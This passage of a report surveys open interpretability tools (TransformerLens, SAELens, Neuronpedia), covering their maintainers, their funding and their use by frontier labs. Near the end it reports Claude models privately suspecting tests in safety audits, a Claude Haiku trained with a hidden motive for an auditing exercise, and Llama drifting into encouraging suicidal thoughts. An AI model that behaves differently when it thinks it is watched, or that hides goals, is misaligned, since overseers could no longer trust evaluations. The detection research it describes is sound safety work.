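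The tools had more influence on which models people applied the method to. After Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia added labels, Gemma 2 became the standard model for work on SAEs. AxBench, SAEBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen all used it. They could have trained SAEs for a newer model, but they would have had to pay for the training and, in AxBench's case, for the labels. Trained SAEs and their labels probably tie researchers to a model more than code does, because somebody has to produce them again for every new model.

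Tools can also keep a method popular after some of its pioneers have moved on. SAELens' downloads more than quadrupled in roughly the year after DeepMind's announcement. Automated installations may account for much of the increase, and some users may have wanted SAEs for discovery, which the negative results didn't address. Still, there is no sign that outsiders abandoned the method when DeepMind's team did.

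Shared tools can change direction when a large laboratory publishes a new method. Neuronpedia, for example, adopted the Jacobian lens soon after Anthropic published it. This suggests that the tools follow the field's interests more than they set them.

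## Who maintains the tools, and who pays?

Maintainers have to keep adding new models and methods to the tools. Each project has usually had only one or two maintainers, and some of their grants covered only two or three months.

### TransformerLens: from researchers to engineers

Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 and joined DeepMind the following year. Joseph Bloom maintained it after him. Bloom had studied computational biology and statistics in Melbourne, then become a data scientist at a software startup. According to Neuronpedia, he worked with academic laboratories and drug companies there. His profile at MATS, the mentoring programme where he worked under Nanda, lists him as a former maintainer of TransformerLens and the creator of SAELens.

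By early 2024 Bloom was busy working on TransformerLens and the training code that became SAELens, and advising Lin on Neuronpedia. At the end of March he asked Bryce Meyer to take over TransformerLens. Meyer was a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience, from embedded computing to API design, but he had been closely involved in AI safety for only about nine months. In his announcement of version 2.0, Meyer wrote that he began part-time in April and hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year.

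Meyer's successor, Jonah Larson, had spent a decade developing enterprise software and knew Meyer from several projects in an earlier job. Larson followed the work on version 3.0 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn and became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson says Meyer needed to step back, but doesn't explain why.

The job passed from researchers who used the library themselves to engineers who had to ask researchers what they needed. Meyer spoke to about a dozen users in his first weeks, and Larson planned a permanent survey. Both got the job through personal contacts, Meyer in a chat with Bloom and Larson through a former colleague. Recruiting this way was quick and has worked so far, but it depends on the departing maintainer knowing someone suitable who is available.

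### Decode Research

SAELens and Neuronpedia belong to Decode Research, an organisation that Bloom and Lin co-founded. It has been tiny from the start. An early funding request, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, lists a team of three: Bloom, Lin and the researcher Curt Tigges. According to its donation page, Decode takes donations through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives money on behalf of projects so they don't have to set up their own. The only donor named on the page is David Chanin, who maintains SAELens.

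Lin is the group's engineer. Before Neuronpedia, he founded a privacy startup and built consumer apps with more than a million downloads. He said in 2023 that he was "by no means an expert in mechanistic interpretability", so he relied on the other two members for research experience, and both later left.

Bloom went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In his profile on the forum LessWrong, he describes himself as running its White Box Evaluations team, which mainly uses mechanistic interpretability to study deceptive models. MATS gives his title as Head of Model Transparency. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) still lists him under Decode, but affiliations on papers can be out of date, so he may have moved shortly before the paper appeared or later.

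Tigges had decided to leave by August 2025. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda regrets his departure and calls him "the main one with a research background", which suggests that Bloom had already left. Nanda asked Chanin to apply for funding to work with Decode. Chanin had worked on the feature absorption paper, with Bloom as a mentor, and has since become SAELens' main developer. The library's suggested citation also credits Tigges and Anthony Duong, another early contributor.

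### What maintainers do all day

Much of the work is reviewing other people's code. When Meyer took over TransformerLens, many pull requests (proposed code changes) had gone unanswered for a long time. In his first month, the project merged about 30 of them, from around 20 people. That cleared the queue, but many bug reports and requests were still open.

Adding a new model took even more effort while the library still rewrote each architecture. Meyer wanted contributors to submit a table of logits to prove that their version matched Hugging Face's, and planned a small tool to produce it because calculating it by hand was a lot to ask of volunteers. The project could then store the table and recalculate it periodically to check whether later changes had altered the model's output. Even the smallest Llama had 7 billion parameters, too many for routine tests. Meyer's best idea was to test tiny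 versions with random weights, as the project later did to check its MiniMax-M2 adapter.

Maintainers also have to avoid breaking their users' code. During the 1.x releases, contributors sometimes renamed entries that other people's programs relied on, so a project written for version 1.0 couldn't safely upgrade to 1.17. With version 2.0, Meyer adopted semantic versioning, in which each part of the version number has a meaning. An update from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 only fixes bugs, 2.5.0 adds features, and 3.0.0 may remove features. If a contributor renames an entry, the old name must keep working as an alias until the next major version. This helps users but gives maintainers more code to test, and Larson points out that these aliases have "a real maintenance cost".

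Some maintenance work is less visible. The project used to generate its documentation from unreleased code, so the documentation described functions that users couldn't install yet. Meyer fixed this by moving new work to a separate branch. He also broke up a file of almost 3,000 lines containing 18 interdependent classes. Users ask questions on Slack, and both Meyer and Larson invited them to book a call. None of this leads to a research paper, which may be why researchers rarely volunteer for it.

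Neuronpedia has server bills as well. The computing request was for 40 million feature dashboards for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, of which Decode had already generated about a fifth. Features from the same SAE can share a run of the language model, but each needs its own label. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per label, the labels alone would cost $40,000. Live tests cost money even when nobody is visiting, because a server has to keep the model loaded. Renting one graphics card at an assumed $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year.

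### How concentrated is the work?

In April 2024, Meyer merged changes from 20 people, an average of 1.5 each. Counting contributors makes TransformerLens look more broadly supported than it is, because most of them contributed only one fix or one model. The backlog had built up because too few people were reviewing changes. A project's bus factor is the number of people who would have to leave before it stalls. TransformerLens had a bus factor of about one in early 2024, and it still has a single primary maintainer.

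Outsiders can't easily tell how many people can approve changes to SAELens. Decode's GitHub page shows about 1,000 stars and 196 forks (copies of the code made by other users), but no public members.

Neuronpedia's home page lists 35 releases, which are sets of SAEs, other tools and data. Chanin made five of them and Bloom made two. The other 28 came from outside Decode's circle, including from universities, companies and individual researchers. But very few people operate Neuronpedia, and they have to load the data, build the pages and keep the servers running.

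Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, gives a rough idea of the project's pace, with 13 posts between the end of March 2025 and early November 2026, eight of them in 2026. The longest gap in 2025 was 14 weeks, and it ended with a post subtitled "We Waited Too Long to Release an Update Post". That post announced a lot of new material, so the gap doesn't mean that work had stopped, but it does suggest that writing announcements was nobody's main job.

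### Small grants from a small circle

Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for his independent research in general, not specifically for TransformerLens. Most later grants for the tools were smaller, and several came through Manifund, which gives selected experts, called regrantors, a budget to distribute as they see fit. Manifund (2025) puts these budgets at $100,000 or more and argues that its regrants come with more detail than those of any other AI safety grant-maker.

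Neuronpedia received its first donation through Manifund, $2,500, in 2023 (Manifund, *Johnny Lin*). Lin soon received another $25,000 from elsewhere, which may have been the three-month grant that an early Neuronpedia post described as about to run out. A year of support from the Long-Term Future Fund then let him work on the project full-time.

The largest grant to Decode with a published amount is $133,000 for general support, recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). This was 0.7% of the $19 million recommended in the round. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded the round, and twelve reviewers advised him on how to divide the money. The six reviewers in the main track accounted for $86,000 of Decode's total, and the other $47,000 came from a calculation that averaged the judgements of all twelve.

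A year later the total rose to $34 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list Decode. The list is incomplete and leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so Decode may not have applied.

In 2025, TransformerLens also sought $10,000 on Manifund for two months of Meyer's work on what became version 3.0, and $3,000 for his mentee Fabian, who had been contributing for about a year. With $30,000, Meyer could manage the library for the rest of 2025. His rate of $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, is modest for an engineer with his experience.

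Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply and paid for the first two months. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and several of his projects would benefit from the improvements, but said he had not been involved in the library for a while and would gain nothing financially. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* also records about $3,000 from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, and about $2,000 from Austin Chen of Manifund. Together the three gave about $18,000, or 60% of the full goal.

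Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development through the end of the year, but didn't name the source. Larson took over in February 2026. The dates are consistent with Meyer's funding having run out, but Larson doesn't give this as the reason.

| Date | Project | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | Manifund regrant | $2,500 |
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | outside Manifund | $25,000 |
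| 2024 | Neuronpedia | Long-Term Future Fund | one year's support, amount not given |
| 2024 | Decode Research | Jaan Tallinn | $133,000 recommended |
| July 2025 | TransformerLens | Nanda's regranting budget | $13,000 |
| July and August 2025 | TransformerLens | Kidd's and Chen's regrants | about $5,000 |
| August 2025 | SAELens and other Decode projects | Nanda's regranting budget | $6,800 |

Nanda is involved at almost every stage. He created TransformerLens, mentored Bloom, and suggested three of the funding requests (for Meyer, Chanin and Neuronpedia's dashboards). He knows the tools well enough to judge quickly whether a request makes sense, so he is a good person to ask. The risk is that the tools depend on his attention and opinion of them. If he lost interest, the maintainers would have to persuade donors who know much less about what a library does.

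Upkeep is also a small part of what he funds. By the figures in Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, he has given away about $587,000 from his regranting budget, and the two grants in the table make up 3.4% of that. One grant for independent research on improving SAEs was $55,000. He funded Chanin's request in full, though, so the low figure for SAELens partly reflects how little Decode asked for.

### Do the laboratories pay?

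Neuronpedia's home page lists Anthropic as a supporter, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and AISTOF, another AI safety fund. The list has no amounts, and a company could also contribute computing credits or staff time. Lin named neither Anthropic nor Open Philanthropy in his March 2025 acknowledgements, so their support may be more recent, although he said he was thanking only some of the contributors.

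Nanda's grants aren't payments from his employer, Google DeepMind. The money comes from Manifund's donors.

It is less clear who paid for the Gemma Scope dashboards. The request describes the amount as agreed in advance but doesn't identify who agreed to it. Nanda expected to fund at least part of it. His Manifund account shows no such payment, and its deposits minus its donations equal the remaining balance to the dollar, so the money must have come from somewhere else. When Chen called the request "a bit sparse", Lin replied that he had worried about revealing details that Google DeepMind might want to keep private. He then added more detail, since the project was public anyway.

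These records don't show how much Neuronpedia costs to run or how long its money will last. Lin closed his old Manifund request because it no longer reflected the project's situation.

### Universities, laboratories or companies?

Universities can offer longer funding. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) announces $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau, whose group develops nnsight and runs NDIF. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes a two-year grant of $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger, one of pyvene's developers. Both grants pay for research, and Geiger's also covers course materials and a mentoring programme, so only part of the money can go to software, but two years is long enough to hire somebody. However, universities reward papers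 more than bug fixes, and students who write the code eventually graduate.

A laboratory could easily afford to fund all three tools, and its own researchers would benefit. But laboratories change direction, as Google DeepMind's team did when it made SAE research a lower priority, and a sponsor may influence what a tool offers. Five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features most prominently come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Anthropic has published many of the field's most popular methods, and visitors want to try them, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. But the funding amounts aren't published, so readers can't judge how much the site depends on a company whose work it displays.

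Companies have far more money than independent researchers. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors that included Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Just 0.1% of that, $50,000, would have paid Meyer for ten months. Goodfire has shared some of its work, including the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia, but the money is meant partly for Ember, a platform it is developing with customers. Investors expect a return, and a free tool that does the same job would compete with Ember.

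Philanthropy therefore remains the best way to fund tools used mainly by students and independent researchers, who can't pay much. McDougall called keeping such libraries running "a neglected and difficult task" when he supported the TransformerLens appeal, and the sums involved support his view. One engineer for each of the three tools, for two years at Meyer's rate, would cost $360,000, about half of the grant to Geiger's group. Good engineers may not stay at that rate, and the figure excludes servers, but even twice as much would be an ordinary research grant. The money should also come from donors outside the present circle, so that two projects don't run short of money at once if one regrantor changes their mind.

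Neuronpedia needs long-term funding more urgently than the libraries do. If nobody maintained TransformerLens, people could keep using their installed version with the models it already supports. Neuronpedia's live tests would stop as soon as nobody paid for the servers. Its code and data have an open licence, so another group could rebuild the dashboards from the public downloads, but every link from a published article to a Neuronpedia feature would stop working unless that group also took over the site's address.

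## Do the frontier laboratories depend on these tools?

There is plenty of public evidence that frontier laboratories publish research through Neuronpedia, where the public can try it, and some that people working with Anthropic build on TransformerLens to study open-weight models. There is almost no public evidence that any laboratory uses a tool started by independent researchers to study its own most capable models, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT. However, companies rarely describe their internal software, so they may use these tools more than they report.

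### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, is a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Earlier SAEs for modern models usually read the residual stream at one layer. Gemma Scope's main advance was to read the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, and the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. This required resources that few outsiders have. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that they used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as running the models again. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in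 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion tokens took about a day. The release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity.

The training ran on DeepMind's own software. Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed the code with help from Arthur Conmy, building on an interpretability codebase written largely by János Kramár. DeepMind has since released Mishax, a library Kramár wrote to adapt this code to the newest Gemma models. Bloom, Lin and Tigges of Decode Research helped build the interactive demo on Neuronpedia, the feature dashboards and the teaching materials. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* directs readers to Neuronpedia to explore the features "without writing code".

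Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, according to its demo page, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a chat version. It includes SAEs as well as transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. The two smallest sizes also have cross-layer transcoders, an Anthropic design in which a feature can write to its own layer and every later one. This design needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoders instead of 26 for a model with 26 layers, and 1,953 for one with 62 layers, which probably explains why the larger models don't have them. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, according to a DeepMind statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

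For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adapted the training code from the first release, and they thank the same three people for their help with Neuronpedia. By then the team had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but Google DeepMind says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it still hopes the suite will be useful to the community. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model page on Hugging Face names SAELens as the library for loading the weights. So DeepMind made the SAEs without Decode's software, but outsiders will mostly use that software to work with them.

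### Attribution graphs and circuit-tracer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace these links for one prompt at a time. The method needs a transcoder for every layer. The researcher runs the model on the prompt, then fixes the attention probabilities and the normalisation divisors at the values they had in that run. The direct routes from one feature to a later one are then linear. If feature i has the activation aᵢ and writes in the direction dᵢ, and feature j reads in the direction eⱼ, then i contributes

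cᵢⱼ = aᵢ · (dᵢᵀ M eⱼ)

to the input of j, where the matrix M stands for the fixed routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and the term in brackets is 0.5. It adds 2 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin". If a "capital" feature adds 1.5 and the bias is −1, the total is 2.5. Without "Texas" it would be only 0.5.

One backward pass from feature j yields the contributions of all earlier features. The software repeats this for the other features and then removes the weak nodes and links. These contributions are exact as long as the fixed parts stay fixed, whereas attribution patching only estimates an effect. However, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one token and not another. Whatever the transcoders failed to capture appears as error nodes, which have no meaning a researcher can look up.

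Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open library for making these graphs. They gave Gemma 2 2B the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and added "California" features at ten times their normal strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Such strong changes show that the features can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses them this way. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports a more convincing test. When he suppressed "Texas" without adding another state, the model answered "Albany", which is still a state capital, as one would expect if the model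 works out the state in a separate step.

Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer in the Anthropic Fellows programme, in which outsiders do research with mentors from the company's staff. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them, and Decode Research built the Neuronpedia version. The transcoders for Gemma came from Google's Gemma Scope. By default, the library's model class extends TransformerLens's HookedTransformer. A single graph on Neuronpedia therefore combined Google's model and transcoders, Anthropic's method, and two tools started by independent researchers, TransformerLens and Neuronpedia. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reports that users had made almost 5,000 graphs on the site two weeks after the release.

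The circuit-tracer library at first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and colleagues later trained transcoders for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open software for feature circuits handled models of up to 2 billion. The library saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them, so Gemma 2 2B fits on the free graphics card in Google's notebook service.

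They also added nnsight as a second engine, which works with any language model on Hugging Face. Their 2025 paper describes it as slower and experimental. By January 2026 it was good enough for Neuronpedia to trace Gemma 3, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The nnsight engine may soon matter more, because TransformerLens plans to remove HookedTransformer in its next major version. If circuit-tracer still extends that class by then, its maintainers will have to rewrite the default engine or stay on an old version of TransformerLens.

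### The Assistant Axis

Companies train their models to behave like a helpful assistant, but a model can still slip into other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates the assistant from these characters. The researchers had models play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a pirate or a consultant. Each role came with five instructions and 240 questions, for 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the remaining answers. The axis is the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average over the roles.

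They then used it to keep models in character, with a method called activation capping. Let v be the axis, scaled to length one, and p = x · v the position of the activation x along it. If τ is the lowest position the researcher allows, capping computes

x′ = x + max(0, τ − p) v.

With τ = 10, an activation at 7 moves up to 10, and one at 12 stays as it is. Ordinary steering would raise both. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress, drifted away from the assistant persona and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this harmful behaviour.

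Christina Lu and Jonathan Michala worked on the project through the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, with three Anthropic employees. Neuronpedia's demo shows the normal and the capped Llama side by side and lets visitors try to make the capped version misbehave. The site had already moved its copy of this model to nnsight.

The experiments covered Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, although Anthropic has its own models. Using open models allowed the team to compare models from three companies, and it lets outsiders repeat the work. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how much they resembled the assistant, and the order of the roles along this axis was very similar (the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models). The results don't show that Claude has the same axis, or that Anthropic caps Claude's activations.

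### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into ordinary text, whereas with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), somebody still has to work out what the features mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes making an NLA from two extra copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation x. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to produce x̂, an estimate of x. Training rewards both copies when x̂ is close to x.

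The reward favours descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Anthropic found that NLAs sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods.

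Anthropic's researchers trained the NLAs and published the training code in May 2026. Neuronpedia built a chat page where visitors can click on a token to read the description of its activation. Bloom asked for a way to edit the model's replies, and Neuronpedia added one.

The hosted NLAs are for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the limit for programs as 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes more than five hours. In July the site added an NLA that an outside contributor, Andy Xu, trained for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts, but it didn't show them the model planning a rhyme, which is one of Anthropic's examples.

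### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, described earlier as a correction of the logit lens, comes from work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Its matrix also averages over later positions in the text:

J = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t,

where h_t is the residual stream at position t in the chosen layer. The lens therefore finds words that the model is inclined to say at some point, as well as the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers can also intervene by exchanging the strengths of two words in an activation. If a model is working out how many legs a spider has, for example, they could swap "spider" and "ant" and see whether the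 answer changes to six.

Gurnee and colleagues explored Claude with their own interactive visualiser and refer readers to Neuronpedia for open models. Anthropic's code fits the lenses, while Neuronpedia provides the pages and runs the models, which come from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Lin and Chanin warn that it is easy to overdo a swap on smaller models, so users may have to restrict it to fewer layers.

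### OpenAI and Alibaba

Neuronpedia started with OpenAI's neuron data, and OpenAI's labelling method was its main one until 2025. The two worked together again in April 2026 on a viewer for a weight-sparse transformer, a small model in which most parameters are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. OpenAI trained it only on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia's usual labelling methods gave useless labels like "snippets of code". They wrote a new method for Python and simplified the sample programs to words in the model's vocabulary. They also warn researchers that the work isn't fully validated yet.

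Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope for one middle layer in each of the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Qwen 3.5. Chanin made them available in SAELens.

### What would stop if the tools vanished?

For most of these releases, the laboratory or its fellows did the research and an outside tool made it easy to try.

| Release | Supplied from outside | Would stop without it | Would continue |
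|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Neuronpedia's feature pages, SAELens for loading | looking up features and their labels in a browser | training, and downloads from Hugging Face |
| circuit-tracer | TransformerLens as default engine, Neuronpedia's pages | the default engine, graphs without an installation | the nnsight engine, on one's own hardware |
| Assistant Axis | Neuronpedia's demo | comparing the normal and capped Llama online | the published code |
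| NLAs | Neuronpedia's chat page and API | free descriptions of two large models' activations | the trained NLAs and Anthropic's training code |
| Jacobian lens | Neuronpedia's pages and servers | readouts for twelve models in a browser | Anthropic's library and its own visualiser |

If Neuronpedia disappeared, the laboratories would still have their results, but far fewer people could test them without programming or renting graphics cards. Either company could afford to build a replacement, and Anthropic already publishes interactive examples for Claude. But research teams may not want to keep a model with 70 billion parameters running indefinitely for the public.

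The laboratories sometimes have to wait for Neuronpedia. In late January 2026, more than a month after DeepMind's demo appeared, Neuronpedia's team was still uploading dashboards and labels for Gemma Scope 2, which covered more than 64 million features in ten models. The team hoped to finish by 14 February. These collaborations also delay the team's other work. In June 2025, Lin apologised to volunteers for not reviewing their code changes because his team had been busy with the attribution graphs. A company that wants its releases to appear on time therefore has a practical reason to help fund the site, apart from any wish to support the field.

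Experiments on open models depend less on any one tool than on the models themselves, which are much harder to replace. Without TransformerLens, Hanna and colleagues would have had to start with nnsight or write their own hooks, which would have delayed circuit-tracer but hardly prevented it. The Gemma Scope training runs wouldn't have changed. The Assistant Axis work could have used different software, but outsiders can't repeat it without models whose activations they can read and change.

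### Claude, Gemini and other private models

Public evidence suggests that Anthropic uses internal software for its work on Claude. It had one such tool, Garcon, by the end of 2021. Anthropic had already drawn attribution graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5 when Hanna and Piotrowski began circuit-tracer. Nobody had yet published an implementation of the algorithm, so the company must have used private code. Neuronpedia displays some of those graphs, but visitors can't make new ones for Claude as they can for Gemma. The visualiser for the Jacobian lens is a third example of internal software.

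Anthropic used NLAs in the safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, partly to check whether a model behaves well in a test only because it recognises the test. In a simulation where Claude could destroy files while programming, the NLA descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned this. They showed such signs for 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. NLA descriptions can contain false claims, so these percentages aren't direct measurements of whether the model suspected a test. But if the NLAs just tended to mention tests, they should have done so in the real conversations too.

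In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools but no NLAs.

NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At an assumed 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 3 million tokens. Once fitted, the Jacobian lens needs only matrix multiplications. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for the same suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the corresponding directions, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had stayed hidden during the test. None of this work needed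 Neuronpedia, which Anthropic used only to offer the methods for open models.

The public evidence about Google DeepMind's software covers Gemma but not Gemini. Lieberum and colleagues describe in-house code running on Google's own chips, so the team probably also studies Gemini with in-house code. OpenAI's joint work with Neuronpedia covered GPT-2 and the small Python model, so it doesn't show how the company examines its best models.

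Goodfire's work gives a better idea of the engineering that very large models require. The company doesn't train frontier models, but it modified an inference server for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, as described earlier. At the reported speed and file size, each machine has to write about 154 megabytes of activations every second without slowing the model down. The server therefore quickly copies each activation into reserved memory on the same graphics card and queues a small record of where the copy is and which texts it belongs to. Background processes can then collect the copies later. Goodfire also added steering to the server, so its engineers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is reasoning.

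Goodfire started from a general serving engine rather than an interpretability library. A laboratory would probably do the same, adding hooks to the engine that already runs its model. TransformerBridge would be little help because it wraps model code from Hugging Face, and Claude's code isn't there. nnsight is a more plausible candidate, since it works with any PyTorch model, and vLLM-Lens has shown that an outside tool can handle a trillion parameters. A laboratory could use either without disclosing it. The public evidence suggests that losing TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia would not stop the study of frontier models, though it might inconvenience people whose use of them isn't public.

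### Methods, people and code

Outsiders have quickly adopted and improved the laboratories' methods. For instance, attribution graphs don't explain attention, so the research group OpenMOSS added features that do, and Neuronpedia now draws the extended graphs for a small Qwen model. Researchers at Meta trained their own transcoders, and Hanna adapted circuit-tracer to load them. In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint study of circuit methods. Four teams shared the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which Lin thinks would have taken a single team longer.

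Such exchanges also help rival companies. DeepMind used Anthropic's method to train cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 and confirmed that they give simpler graphs than single-layer transcoders. DeepMind could have done this from Anthropic's papers alone, but Neuronpedia gave both companies a common place to show the results.

The laboratories have also used ideas from independent researchers. For Gemma Scope, DeepMind read the attention output at the same point as an earlier paper by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Bloom and others. DeepMind finished training some of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 with a short phase that Adam Karvonen, who led SAEBench, had refined. Lin and Chanin note that Anthropic's NLAs also build on earlier research, including work by Karvonen and colleagues. The laboratories and independent researchers aren't entirely separate, however, since Conmy and Nanda of DeepMind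 co-wrote the attention paper.

The laboratories probably depend more on people from these projects than on the tools themselves. Nanda joined DeepMind after creating TransformerLens. The first Gemma Scope paper lists Conmy, an early user of the library, among DeepMind's researchers. McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorials, later led Gemma Scope 2 and also co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing. Newcomers can still follow this route through MATS, where Nanda supervises fellows. Lin advertised the places on Neuronpedia's blog and wrote that many earlier participants had no research experience.

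These are a few well-known careers, not a count of everyone the laboratories hired, and these people might have been hired without the tools. The tools probably helped, though, because they let newcomers produce work that a laboratory could judge before hiring them. Without TransformerLens, DeepMind would have nearly the same software, but its interpretability team might include different people.

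A laboratory's internal use of outside code is the hardest kind of dependence to document. Among the tools discussed here, circuit-tracer is the closest to an example, since it came out of an Anthropic programme and runs on TransformerLens, but Anthropic published it for use with open models. McDougall and colleagues say they trained Gemma Scope 2 using a variant of Leo Gao's sparse kernels, which save time by skipping features that are zero. However, Gao is a researcher at OpenAI, and DeepMind may have rewritten his code for its own chips.
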